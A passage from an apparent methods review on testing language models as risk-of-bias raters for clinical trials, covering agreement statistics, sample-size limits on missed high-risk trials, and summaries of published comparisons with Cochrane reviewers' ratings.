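A panel provides each person's own ratings, so researchers can test directly whether a model is as good as another rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to do this with at least three people and between 50 and 100 items. With three reviewers, the tester sets one aside and checks, for each trial, whether that reviewer or the model agrees more with the other two, then repeats this for each of the other reviewers. The model gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and it passes if it is shown to be no worse than at least half of the people. The paper suggests that high-stakes fields could require more than half.

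*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for data in which different people rated different items. It replaces one human rating of each item with the model's and measures how much agreement falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by a tenth, so a panel's agreement can fall from 0.40 to 0.34. In trials of 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the models passed only 95 of 201 comparisons, even with the best prompt for each model. The result depended mainly on the task, so a pass on some other task is weak evidence that a model can judge risk of bias.

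Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Minozzi's raters fell below that on the overall RoB 2 rating. When reviewers agree so little, it hardly matters whether a model matches their ratings.

### Kappa when most trials get the same rating

A model's kappa also depends on which trials the tester chose. The table gives four invented sets of 100 trials. AC1 is the version of Gwet's AC for unweighted categories.

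| | Both rate high | Only A rates high | Only B rates high | Neither rates high | Agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mostly high | 90 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Never agree on "not high" | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| B always says "high" | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The first two sets have the same 92% agreement and the same number of disagreements in each direction. Expected agreement is 0.50 in the balanced set but 0.89 in the second, so kappa drops from 0.84 to 0.29. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect with 60 eyes. The examiners agreed on 53, and kappa was 0.18. Kappa rose to 0.77 when the researchers rebalanced the data without changing the number of agreements.

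Kappa can also change when the raters' skill does not. Bland's teaching notes, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, derive the general formula. Two people who are each right 80% of the time have a kappa of 0.36 when half of the trials are flawed, but 0.17 when only a tenth are. A perfect model's kappa against one of them would also fall, from 0.60 to 0.35. A test on a review like the one of services for older people could easily give a low kappa that reflects the share of flawed trials in the review more than the model's skill.

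Gwet's AC1 corrects for chance differently. It is (agreement − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2π(1 − π) and π is the average share of trials that the two raters call high. In the second row π is 0.94, so γ is only 0.11 and AC1 is 0.91. AC1 assumes that raters guess on some trials and are certain about the rest, and that lopsided ratings suggest little guessing. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 whenever one category holds more than 60% of cases. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, supports AC1 with psychiatric diagnoses. For one personality disorder, pairs of clinicians who agreed on at least 88% of patients had kappas as low as 0.57, while AC1 was never below 0.76.

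Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that γ is the rate at which two unconnected raters would *disagree*. For a given percentage of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the ratings become more lopsided, which is when high agreement is easiest to get. In the third row, the raters agree as little as they can when each rates 90 trials high risk, yet AC1 is still 0.76. In the last row, a program that rates every trial high risk without opening the file gets 0.95. Vach and Gerke were responding partly to a dispute about risk of bias, in which a letter had criticised a reliability study for using kappa instead of AC1.

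They also object to describing AC1 values with labels such as "moderate" and "substantial", which other researchers devised for kappa. Even for kappa, the labels are of limited use because, as Bland notes, what counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for. *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a 2026 review in which GPT-4o answered the RoB 2 signalling questions, set a weighted kappa of 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement. In the balanced example, a perfect model would only just reach that threshold against a reviewer who was right 80% of the time, while a model that shared most of the reviewer's mistakes would easily exceed it. Testers can avoid much of this argument by publishing the full table of counts, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

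### A limit on lenient errors

The table of counts is also necessary because neither kappa nor AC1 shows which way the errors go. Suppose a test has 50 flawed trials and 50 sound ones. One model's only errors are passing 20 flawed trials, and another's are flagging 20 sound ones. Both agree with the reference on 80 trials, and both have a kappa of 0.60 and an AC1 of 0.62. But of the 70 trials that the first model passes, 20 are flawed, while all 30 that the second passes are sound.

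Gandhi and colleagues measured whether o3 was harsher or more lenient than the panel by scoring low risk as 0, some concerns as 1 and high risk as 2, then averaging the differences. On the overall rating, o3 was 0.18 points harsher, which could be due to chance. But strict errors cancel lenient ones in an average. The panel rated 11 trials high risk, and o3 gave only five of them that rating.

A tester who cares most about flawed trials getting through can limit the miss rate, for example by requiring that the model miss fewer than 10% of high-risk trials. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of catching all *n* high-risk trials in a test would be 0.9 to the power of *n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 29. Catching 29 out of 29 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the model's miss rate is below 10%. A 5% limit requires 59 out of 59. If the tester allows one miss, the test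 needs 46 high-risk trials for the 10% limit and 93 for the 5% limit.

Only high-risk trials count towards these totals. The panel in the o3 test rated 22% of its trials high risk. At that rate, a tester would need about 130 trials overall for the 10% limit and 270 for the 5% limit. o3 couldn't have passed with 50 trials, because even if it had caught all 11 high-risk ones, its true miss rate could have been as high as 24%.

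Errors in the reference distort this test too. If a fifth of the trials labeled high risk in the reference are sound, a perfect model will seem to miss 20% of them and fail. The test needs a reference in which experts have rechecked each disagreement, or a set of trials with documented flaws. It also needs a limit on strict errors, because a model that rates every trial high risk never misses a flawed one.

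Cochrane has set limits for AI tools that screen studies or extract data, but not for tools that assess risk of bias. It is trying out AI tools on about 15 review updates in a study called CESAR, and Flemyng lists when it will stop using one. Cochrane will stop using a screening tool if the tool finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The corresponding figures for data extraction are 92% and 97%.

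Under these rules, a tool stays in the study until the data show that it is inadequate, which reverses the burden of proof in the calculation above. A screening tool that found 27 of 30 relevant studies would stay, because its interval reaches 98%. That is reasonable in a study designed to compare tools with traditional methods, but staying in doesn't show that a tool is safe to use alone.

### Facts, known bad sources and conclusions

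Some standards depend less on how people rate trials. For example, a tester can check whether a model answers the signalling questions correctly, since many of them ask what the trialists did. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025) tested four language models this way on QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. An answer counted as correct only if the reasoning behind it was also right, and the models scored between 67% and 77%. Checking the reasoning helps because a model that always answered "yes" to an easy question would often be right by luck.

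A high score would show that a model can find and understand what a report contains, but it would be weaker evidence about the final ratings. Hartling and colleagues found that reviewers can note the same facts and still disagree, and the signalling questions that decide a rating are often the least factual ones, like the one about self-reported pain in the knee-pain trial. Also, if a rating depends on ten answers and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, although many wrong answers would leave the rating unchanged.

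Known bad sources, such as trials retracted for fabrication, are a firmer standard than another reviewer's opinion. But a model might recognise a notorious paper from its training data, or only be able to spot the kind of fraud people have already caught. This standard also measures trustworthiness more than risk of bias.

The test also has to include sound sources, in realistic proportions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trials are fabricated, and a model flags 90% of those and 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag 18 fabricated trials and 49 genuine ones, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings will be false. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 95% of the same model's warnings would be correct.

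Readers of a review mostly care about its conclusion, so a tester could check whether the conclusion stays the same when the model's ratings replace the human ones. This is the most practical standard but probably the least informative about the model. If every trial in a review points the same way, even random ratings won't change the conclusion. A tester also can't assume that the original conclusion was right, since another human team's ratings might have changed it too. Each review supplies only one result, so by the same arithmetic as before, a tester would need 29 reviews with no changed conclusion to show that the model changes the conclusion in fewer than 10% of reviews. Those 29 would have to resemble the reviews where people plan to use the model.

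### Whether it is enough to match people

The argument for accepting human-level performance is that reviews already rely on people who often disagree, and guideline writers still use those reviews. A model that does no worse leaves readers no worse off and saves hours of work on every trial. It would be odd to reject it for failing to meet a standard that no reviewer meets. Calderon and colleagues even allow the model to be slightly worse than a person, because it costs less.

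This is persuasive when the model replaces one of two reviewers and the other is still a person who reads each trial. Even then, a second rating is useful only if it catches mistakes the first one missed. A model that makes most of the same errors as the human reviewer will catch few of them, but it will still score well on any test of agreement.

The case for asking more is stronger when a model works alone or on a large scale. A widely used model may make the same mistake in every review, whereas different human teams make different mistakes. Average performance can also hide a weakness in one domain. Sahu notes that Claude 2's kappa was 0.31 for missing data but 0.10 for selective reporting, so a single overall figure would mislead a team mainly worried about selective reporting. For a model that works alone, a limit on lenient errors in each domain seems a reasonable minimum, with matching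 human agreement as an extra check.

A pass also applies only to the model version tested. Sahu cites research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got noticeably better at some tasks and worse at others within a few months, and proposes re-evaluating models continuously. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues agree, and want testers always to report the model version, the date and the prompts. Once a panel has rated a set of trials, running a new model on it costs very little. But if the panel publishes its ratings so that others can check them, later models may learn the answers in training.

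## Studies comparing AI ratings of clinical studies with human ratings

RobotReviewer, the 2016 program for RoB 1, learned from ratings that Cochrane reviewers had already published. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its dataset contained 12,808 trials. The program is a support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples, without written guidance, which words tend to go with which rating. It might learn, for instance, that "computer-generated" usually goes with low risk, but not why a computer makes a good randomiser.

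RobotReviewer's developers, Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace, tested it on trials that more than one Cochrane review had rated for risk of bias. The program matched the published rating about 71% of the time, while a second Cochrane review matched the first about 78% of the time. The task was fairly easy, because the program only had to separate low risk from everything else.

Language models don't need thousands of labelled trials, so many teams have been able to run their own tests since 2023.

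### The first tests of chatbots

The best early results come from *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024). Between August and October 2023, the researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude a structured prompt and had them rate 30 trials using a version of the RoB 1 risk-of-bias tool modified by a group at McMaster University. ChatGPT's ratings matched those of three experts 84.5% of the time, and Claude's matched 89.5% of the time. Rating a trial took each model about a minute.

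Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, found these results surprising. They point out that the 30 trials came from only three reviews, and that the researchers didn't specify the model versions and counted only two possible ratings, low and high. The models also did worse in some domains than their averages suggest, with F1 scores below 0.50 on missing data and selective reporting. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of a model's positive ratings that are correct, and a low F1 alongside high accuracy usually means that the model does badly on the rarer rating.

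Tests with RoB 2 went much worse. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026) summarise several in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*. Pitre's team compared GPT-4 with Cochrane reviewers on 157 trials from 34 reviews and found a kappa of 0.16 for the overall rating. Kuitunen's team tested the later GPT-4o twice and found a kappa of 0.24 on 100 trials from leading journals, then 0.43 on 61 trials in newborns.

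The Freiburg test of Claude 2 is the most carefully documented of this group. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues drew 100 trials from 78 Cochrane reviews and had Claude rate each domain with a separate prompt. They assumed a kappa of 0.7 when they calculated how many trials they needed, but the actual kappa was 0.22, as noted earlier. Claude matched the Cochrane reviewers' overall rating on 41 of the 100 trials. Among single domains, agreement was highest for measurement of the outcome, at 71%.

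The team then reread the articles for the 18 disagreements in which one side had rated a domain low risk and the other high. They agreed with the Cochrane reviewers on six and with Claude on none. They thought both were wrong on the other 12, which they would have rated "some concerns". Some of the milder disagreements came from Claude's reading errors, such as getting the percentage of missing data wrong or ignoring a protocol. Others were matters of judgement, such as whether patients who knew their treatment were likely to have departed from the plan.

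### Four models on 200 trials

*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings of 200 trials with the published ratings. Half of the trials came from ten Cochrane reviews that used RoB 1, and the rest came from six meta-analyses that used RoB 2 and appeared in leading medical journals. The researchers gave each model the full article, the protocol if they had one, and a prompt adapted from the 2024 test with the McMaster tool. Each model rated every trial twice, in separate sessions. The comparison took place between March and May 2025 and followed a preregistered plan.

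| Model | κ with reviewers, RoB 1 | κ with reviewers, RoB 2 | High-risk trials caught, RoB 2 | κ between two runs, RoB 1 | κ between two runs, RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.36 | 0.06 | 55% | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 (Google) | 0.27 | 0.13 | 5% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 20% | 0.71 | 0.52 |

With RoB 2, all four confidence intervals for agreement with reviewers include zero, so the results are too uncertain to rank the models. Gemini's agreement score of 0.13 is not a good reason to prefer it, since it missed 95% of the trials that reviewers had rated high risk. DeepSeek v3 did about as well as o3, although only o3 works through a problem in steps before answering.

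Nyrhi and colleagues think that the models handle simple categories but do poorly when a rating depends on context, which would explain why the models did better with RoB 1 than with RoB 2. That may be true, but their design can't show it, because the RoB 1 kappas cover the seven separate domains, while the RoB 2 kappas cover the overall rating, which is harder to agree on. The two sets of kappas also come from different trials, rated by different teams.

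When Nyrhi and colleagues had no protocol to attach, they told the models to look for one. The models identified the correct registration numbers but never retrieved a document. The researchers had used the basic chat mode with no extra features, so the models may not have been able to search the web. Some models then marked trials down for selective reporting because they had no protocol to check.

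To see how much this mattered, the researchers replaced the models' selective-reporting ratings with the reviewers' own wherever the protocol was missing, then recalculated the overall ratings. As expected, agreement on selective reporting rose, reaching as high as 0.96. But o3's kappa for the overall rating stayed at about 0.05, and DeepSeek's rose only from 0.12 to 0.19. The models were also stricter than the reviewers in other domains.

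The RoB 2 reference ratings may have put the models at a further disadvantage. At least two of the six meta-analyses, on stroke and on heart failure after a heart attack, used individual participant data, meaning the reviewers obtained the original records from the trialists. With those records, reviewers can often settle questions about missing data or selective reporting that can't be answered from the article alone.

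### Applying the RoB 2 algorithm to a model's own answers

Once a model has answered the RoB 2 signalling questions, ordinary software can turn the answers into ratings without error. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* tested whether using software for this step helps. The researchers drew 46 trials from Cochrane reviews and used six to refine their prompt and 40 for the test, which they finished in August 2024. Half of the 40 were the assignment trials mentioned earlier, and the other half were the adherence trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated every trial twice. Three trained reviewers rated the same trials from the main article alone, so that they had the same information as Claude.

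Claude answered 83% of the signalling questions correctly, but its ratings didn't always follow from its answers, so the researchers used the algorithm to derive ratings from those answers. Agreement with the reviewers rose most in the domain for deviations from the intended interventions, from 55% to 95% for the 20 adherence trials. For measurement of the outcome, it rose from 76% to 85%. Agreement on the overall rating rose from 70% to 90% for the adherence trials but barely changed for the assignment trials, where it was about 65%.

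The rise from 55% to 95% is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk in this domain. A program that always answered "high" would also have scored 95%. The algorithm mainly corrected Claude's tendency to give a lower rating after answers that implied high risk.

The three published figures for this domain are also inconsistent, so at least one must be wrong. The reviewers agreed with the Cochrane ratings on 95% of the trials, and the algorithm's ratings agreed with the reviewers' on 95%. The algorithm's ratings should therefore agree with Cochrane's on at least 90%, but the researchers report 77.5%.

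The algorithm also can't correct a wrong answer. In one case Claude quoted the statement that a psychologist had produced the allocation list with Excel's random-number function, but then answered "no information" on whether the sequence was random. In other cases it miscounted the people who had been randomised or had finished the trial, which led to errors in its later answers about missing data.

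Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, instead wrote the algorithm into the prompt as a set of rules. They tested o3-mini-high, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, on 29 trials between December 2024 and February 2025. The model's ratings matched 73% of the Cochrane reviewers' domain ratings in one run and 76% in the other, with "some concerns" and "high" counted as one category. Of the 74 disagreements, the researchers attributed 55 to different judgments of the same facts and 19 to the model extracting different facts. Hartling and colleagues found a similar pattern when people disagreed with each other.

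Huang and colleagues tested the steps on a larger scale with the LogiMed-RoB benchmark. Ten models answered the signalling questions, rated the five domains and gave an overall rating for 626 published RoB 2 assessments covering 201 trials. The researchers checked whether each step followed from the one before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 Google model, did best. It was right 99% of the time about which follow-up questions applied, and 88% of its domain ratings were the ones the algorithm would have given. But it completed only 45% of the assessments without any inconsistency.

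Huang and colleagues call this a collapse, but small error rates add up over several steps. If each domain rating is consistent 88% of the time, all five will be consistent only about 52% of the time. Consistency is also not the same as accuracy, because the benchmark counts every departure from the algorithm as a failure, even though reviewers may override it.

Their results on accuracy are harder to interpret. In one analysis, they ran the models' answers through the algorithm and compared the results with the published domain ratings. Agreement rose from 68% to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 61% to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and hardly at all for GPT-5.1. A weaker model, Qwen3 32B, improved from 35% to 58%.

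Another analysis in the same paper contradicts this for the stronger models. In that analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro's direct rating was right and the algorithm's was wrong in 635 of 2,769 domain ratings, while the reverse was true in 170. On those counts, the direct ratings would be about 17 percentage points more accurate. The two analyses agree only about the weaker models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Maverick, which both did better with the algorithm. Whether the algorithm makes stronger models more accurate is therefore still an open question. A good practical reason to use it anyway is that a reviewer can see exactly which answer led to a rating.

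The rest of the benchmark covers 659 trials from two older RoB 1 datasets, RoBIn and RoBBR, which pair each rating with a supporting quotation from the article. Huang and colleagues asked the models for both. They call a correct rating a "blind guess" if the model's quotation overlaps too little with the reviewers' quotation. By their main threshold, 32% to 48% of all ratings were blind guesses. The label seems unfair, because a trial report often gives the same fact in two places. When the researchers relaxed the threshold from near-identical text to slight overlap, Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 46.5% to 3.1%.

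It is more worrying that the models' ratings differed from the reviewers' 19% to 40% of the time even when both quoted nearly the same text.

### Newer models, other tools and automatic prompts

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk of Bias* (Nagao and Kawakita, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that newer models do better. Nagao and Kawakita gave three models the same prompt, containing the full RoB 2 algorithm, and the same 180 trials from reviews in an obstetrics journal. GPT-5 matched the published overall rating on 60% to 62% of trials across three runs, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.40. GPT-4o matched 45% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43%. Because the trials, prompt and reference ratings were the same for all three, the gap of at least 15 points is hard to attribute to anything but the models. However, all the trials came from one specialty, and GPT-5 still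 disagreed with the reviewers on about two trials in five.

Results for non-randomised studies are worse. Wang, Murad and Rajjo (2026) tested versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT with ROBINS-I on 171 studies that two human teams had already rated. They made the test easier by including only studies where the two teams agreed and scoring a model only where its own two runs agreed. Even so, Gemini matched the humans' overall rating on 40% of studies and GPT on 23%. Claude's agreement ranged from 14% to 69% across domains.

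They also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.67 for Gemini's overall rating. Ordinary AC1 can't be higher than the percentage agreement, so this version must give partial credit for near misses. ROBINS-I has more rating levels than RoB 2, which leaves more room for near misses. The 40% agreement is easier to interpret.

Vidor and colleagues compared four models' ratings with their human reviewers' consensus on the nine trials described earlier, using the simpler ROBUST-RCT tool. Agreement (AC2) ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. These figures aren't comparable with the reviewers' own kappa of 0.49, because AC2 is usually higher than kappa when most ratings fall in the same category.

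A computer can also write the prompt. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, used GEPA, a method in which one model rates example trials and a second uses the results to rewrite the instructions. The program repeats this hundreds of times and keeps the versions that score best. The researchers supplied 30 examples with known ratings for each RoB 1 domain. In September and October 2025, they tested the finished prompts on 100 trials.

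For two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, kappa for agreement with human reviewers was 0.60 for the random sequence, 0.30 for concealment, 0.11 for missing data and slightly below zero for selective reporting. The prompts had directed the models to look for explicit statements. That works for the random sequence, because a good report names the method. It works less well for missing data, because human reviewers often got the numbers from a flow diagram and the models were given only the text.

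The table summarises the main tests in rough order of date.

| Study | Model and date of test | Sample and tool | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* | ChatGPT and Claude, 2023 | 30 trials, modified RoB 1 | Three experts | 84.5% and 89.5% |
| Pitre's team | GPT-4, 2023 | 157 trials, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | κ 0.16 overall |
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2, February 2024 | 100 trials, RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 41%, κ 0.22 overall |
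| *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 40 trials, RoB 2 | Three reviewers' consensus | 65% (assignment) and 70% (adherence) overall |
| Lai, Lin and Liu | o3-mini-high, winter 2024–25 | 29 trials, RoB 2 with two ratings | Cochrane reviews | 73% and 76% of domain ratings |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Four models, spring 2025 | 200 trials, RoB 1 and RoB 2 | Published reviews | κ 0.27–0.39 (RoB 1), 0.06–0.13 (RoB 2) |
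| Li and colleagues | GPT-5 Nano and Mini, autumn 2025 | 100 trials, RoB 1 | Published reviews | κ −0.04 to 0.60 by domain |
| Nagao and Kawakita | GPT-5, published 2026 | 180 trials, RoB 2 | Published reviews | 60–62%, κ 0.36–0.40 overall |
| Vidor and colleagues | Four models, published 2026 | 9 trials, ROBUST-RCT | Reviewers' consensus | AC2 0.46–0.69 |
| Wang, Murad and Rajjo | Gemini and GPT, published 2026 | 171 non-randomised studies, ROBINS-I | Ratings on which two teams agreed | 40% and 23% overall |
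| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, published 2026 | 201 trials, RoB 2 | Published ratings | 68% of domain ratings |

### Why the results differ so much

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a systematic review, found that the share of incorrect risk-of-bias ratings ranged from 10% to 56% across studies, with a median of 27%. Improvements in models explain some of that range, but the best scores in the table come from 2023, so other factors must matter more.

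A model's measured accuracy depends partly on how many rating levels the researchers count. If a model rates a study "some concerns" and the reviewers rated it "high", the model is wrong on a three-level scale but right on a two-level scale that combines those ratings. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* scored three models both ways with RoB 2. On randomisation and selective reporting, the models were right 93% to 98% of the time with two levels, and much less often when the exact rating had to match.

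Agreement also depends on the assessment tool. People and models agree readily on whether an article reports something. *Agreement between large language models, human reviewers, and authors* used STROBE, a reporting checklist for observational studies, and found 85% agreement among two recent models (ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro), independent reviewers and the articles' own authors. RoB 2 requires raters to judge what an omission or flaw probably did to the result, which is harder for people and models alike. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) used a different tool for environmental health studies and again found only moderate agreement.

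Accuracy also depends on how many of the trials have the same rating, so a figure of 75% or 80% means little unless readers know what giving every trial the same rating would have scored. In the test by Lai, Lin and Liu, the Cochrane reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 domains low risk. A program that rated every domain low risk would have been right 79% of the time, more often than o3-mini in either run. In the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reviewers had given 15 of the 20 assignment trials an overall rating of "some concerns", so giving them all that rating would have scored 75%, compared with Claude's 65%. In Li and colleagues' sample, 89% of trials were low risk for selective reporting, but their best prompts reached only 78%. The models' ratings still had some value, because o3-mini identified more than half of the domains with a problem, and a program that rated everything low risk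 would have identified none.

#### Protocols and other missing information

A model most needs a document other than the article when it rates selective reporting. Nagao and Kawakita found the lowest agreement in this domain, 47% to 51% across the three models they tested. They think this is probably because the models couldn't check trial registries.

In the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, researchers compared the same set of Claude's ratings with two sets of human ratings. On selective reporting, Claude agreed with 94% of the ratings by reviewers who had read only the article, and with 74% of the Cochrane ratings. Cochrane reviewers can use protocols and registries, so differences in what the reviewers had read probably explain at least part of the gap. The two groups may also have applied different standards.

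Attaching a protocol doesn't guarantee better ratings. Claude 2 agreed with Cochrane about equally often whether or not Eisele-Metzger and colleagues could give it a protocol or registry entry, and it sometimes overlooked the documents it was given.

#### Prompts

Li and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test several published prompts on their own sample of 100 trials. The prompt that had produced accuracies of 84.5% and 89.5% in the 2024 test had a median accuracy of 49% across the domains. The Freiburg prompt reached 42%, and the automatically written prompts from Li's team reached 59%.

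The comparison is unfair to the older prompts. The 2024 prompt asks for answers such as "probably yes", which its designers counted as low or high risk but Li and colleagues counted as "unclear". The Freiburg team wrote theirs for RoB 2, while the automatic prompts learned from examples rated with RoB 1. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which prompt is best. The fall from almost 90% to about 50% still shows that a result from one set of trials and one way of scoring may not carry over to another.

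Changing only the prompt seems to matter less. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tested three prompts with Claude 2 on the same trials. Its overall ratings agreed with the human ratings 41%, 42% and 47% of the time, and the prompt with the highest agreement had the lowest kappa.

#### The reference, and whether the models had seen it

Published ratings contain mistakes as well as differences of judgement. Lai, Lin and Liu found what they believed was a typing error in the Cochrane ratings of one trial, affecting three domains. Correcting it lowered the accuracy of o3-mini's second run on one of those domains, because the model's rating had matched the error. In the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average agreement across the domains was 74% with the researchers' own reviewers and 65% with Cochrane. Gandhi and colleagues found a similar but less certain gap with o3.

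A reference can also be too easy to match if a model has already read it. Nyrhi and colleagues say they can't rule this out, since their reviews dated from 2023 to 2025. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues described the whole RoB 2 procedure in their main prompt without naming it, so that the name wouldn't prompt Claude to recall a published table. Their shortest prompt gave Claude little guidance and so left more room for recall. It produced slightly higher agreement, at 47%, but a kappa of only 0.19.

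This is a weak test of memorisation, but it gives no sign that Claude was repeating Cochrane's ratings from memory. The low scores are also some evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the published ratings should have matched far more of them. Memorisation is a bigger concern for high scores and for newer models.

### How far models agree with themselves

In nearly every test, a model's ratings match its own ratings from another run more closely than they match human ratings, but the match between runs is far from perfect. In the 2023 test with the McMaster tool, ChatGPT gave the same rating twice 84% of the time and Claude 87%. The kappas above 0.80 from that test measure agreement between two runs of the same model, but later papers quote them as agreement with the experts.

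Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same rating when run again 85% of the time on average, but less than 70% of the time for the overall rating of assignment trials. Lai, Lin and Liu found 89% agreement between runs of o3-mini across all domains. The kappas were about 0.85 for randomisation, measurement and selective reporting, 0.56 for missing data and 0.39 for deviations from the intended interventions. Minozzi's human raters also agreed least on that last domain. Nagao and Kawakita describe GPT-5's consistency over three runs as substantial to near-perfect.

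A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues turned it as low as possible and ran Claude 2 three times on each trial. The ratings still varied for 32 of the 100 trials, so they used each trial's most common rating. Claude agreed with Cochrane about as well on those 32 trials as on the other 68, so a reviewer could not have used variation here to decide which ratings to check by hand.

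AI ratings can be consistent and still be wrong. The version of Claude that Wang, Murad and Rajjo tested gave the same ROBINS-I rating both times in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the domain, but agreed poorly with human raters. In Nyrhi and colleagues' test, o3's repeated RoB 2 ratings agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.48, but its agreement with the reviewers had a kappa of only 0.06. Random variation therefore can't explain most of its disagreement with them. o3 seems to have applied a fairly steady standard that differed from the reviewers', so taking the majority rating from ten runs would mainly give a more precise estimate of that standard.

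### How researchers describe their own results

In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies of language models in systematic reviews, published or posted up to December 2025. The studies covered every stage of a review, including searching for articles and extracting data, and contained 440 separate tests. Two of the researchers, Honghao Lai and Long Ge, had also worked on the 2023 test with the McMaster tool and the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they were partly examining their own field's practices.

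Researchers mostly worded their claims cautiously. In 47.5% of the tests, they said that a model was ready for practical use, but they qualified the claim 93% of the time. In 65% of the tests, they said that a model had outperformed something else.

The methods were less careful than the wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, reporting averaged 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for the study protocol, so another team would often struggle to repeat the work. In 439 of the 440 tests, the researchers didn't report fixing the test set before they started improving their prompt. If researchers adjust a prompt while they can see how it scores on the test trials, they will tend to keep changes that suit those trials, and the final score will be too high.

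Some of the teams described above took this precaution, though they didn't describe it in those words. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues developed their prompts on 30 trials, which they then excluded from the real test, and posted the prompts online before the test began. The team that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet set aside six trials for the same purpose, and Lai, Lin and Liu set aside three. A prompt developed on so few trials can easily end up fitted to their quirks, but that would lower the score on the real test, and understating the AI's performance is safer than overstating it.

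## Whether AI appraisers err towards leniency or strictness

Most tests report only how well a model agrees with people, not whether its errors are lenient or strict. A few give enough detail to count the two kinds of error separately, and which kind is more common varies from test to test. This variation comes partly from the models and partly from the mix of trials and the people whose ratings served as the reference.

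### GPT-4o on the methods sections of 75 trials

Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, took one trial from each of 75 Cochrane reviews and asked the February 2025 version of GPT-4o for an overall RoB 1 rating. They gave it only the methods section of each trial report because ChatGPT could handle only about 3,000 words when they wrote their protocol. The limit no longer applied when they ran the test, but they followed the protocol anyway. The table compares GPT-4o's ratings with the Cochrane reviewers' consensus.

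| | GPT-4o: low | GPT-4o: unclear | GPT-4o: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers: low** | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| **Reviewers: unclear** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| **Reviewers: high** | 12 | 13 | 28 | 53 |

GPT-4o matched the reviewers on 38 trials, was more lenient on 30 and was stricter on 7. It gave a low-risk rating to 12 of the 53 trials that reviewers had rated high risk, but never gave a high-risk rating to a trial that they had rated low risk.

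These figures probably overstate GPT-4o's leniency. The reviewers had given 53 of the 75 trials the worst possible rating, so the model could be too strict only on the other 22. A program that picked one of the three ratings at random would make about 39 lenient errors and 11 strict ones on this set. GPT-4o was too lenient on 30 of the 63 trials where that was possible (48%) and too strict on 7 of 22 (32%). These rates are a fairer comparison than the raw counts. They still suggest a lean towards leniency, but with only 22 trials in the second group, the difference could be due to chance.

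### Three sets of ratings for the same 50 trials

Gandhi and colleagues got the opposite result with o3, which read the full articles. They compared its ratings with those of the original review authors and those of their own panel.

| Rater | Low | Some concerns | High |
|---|---|---|---|
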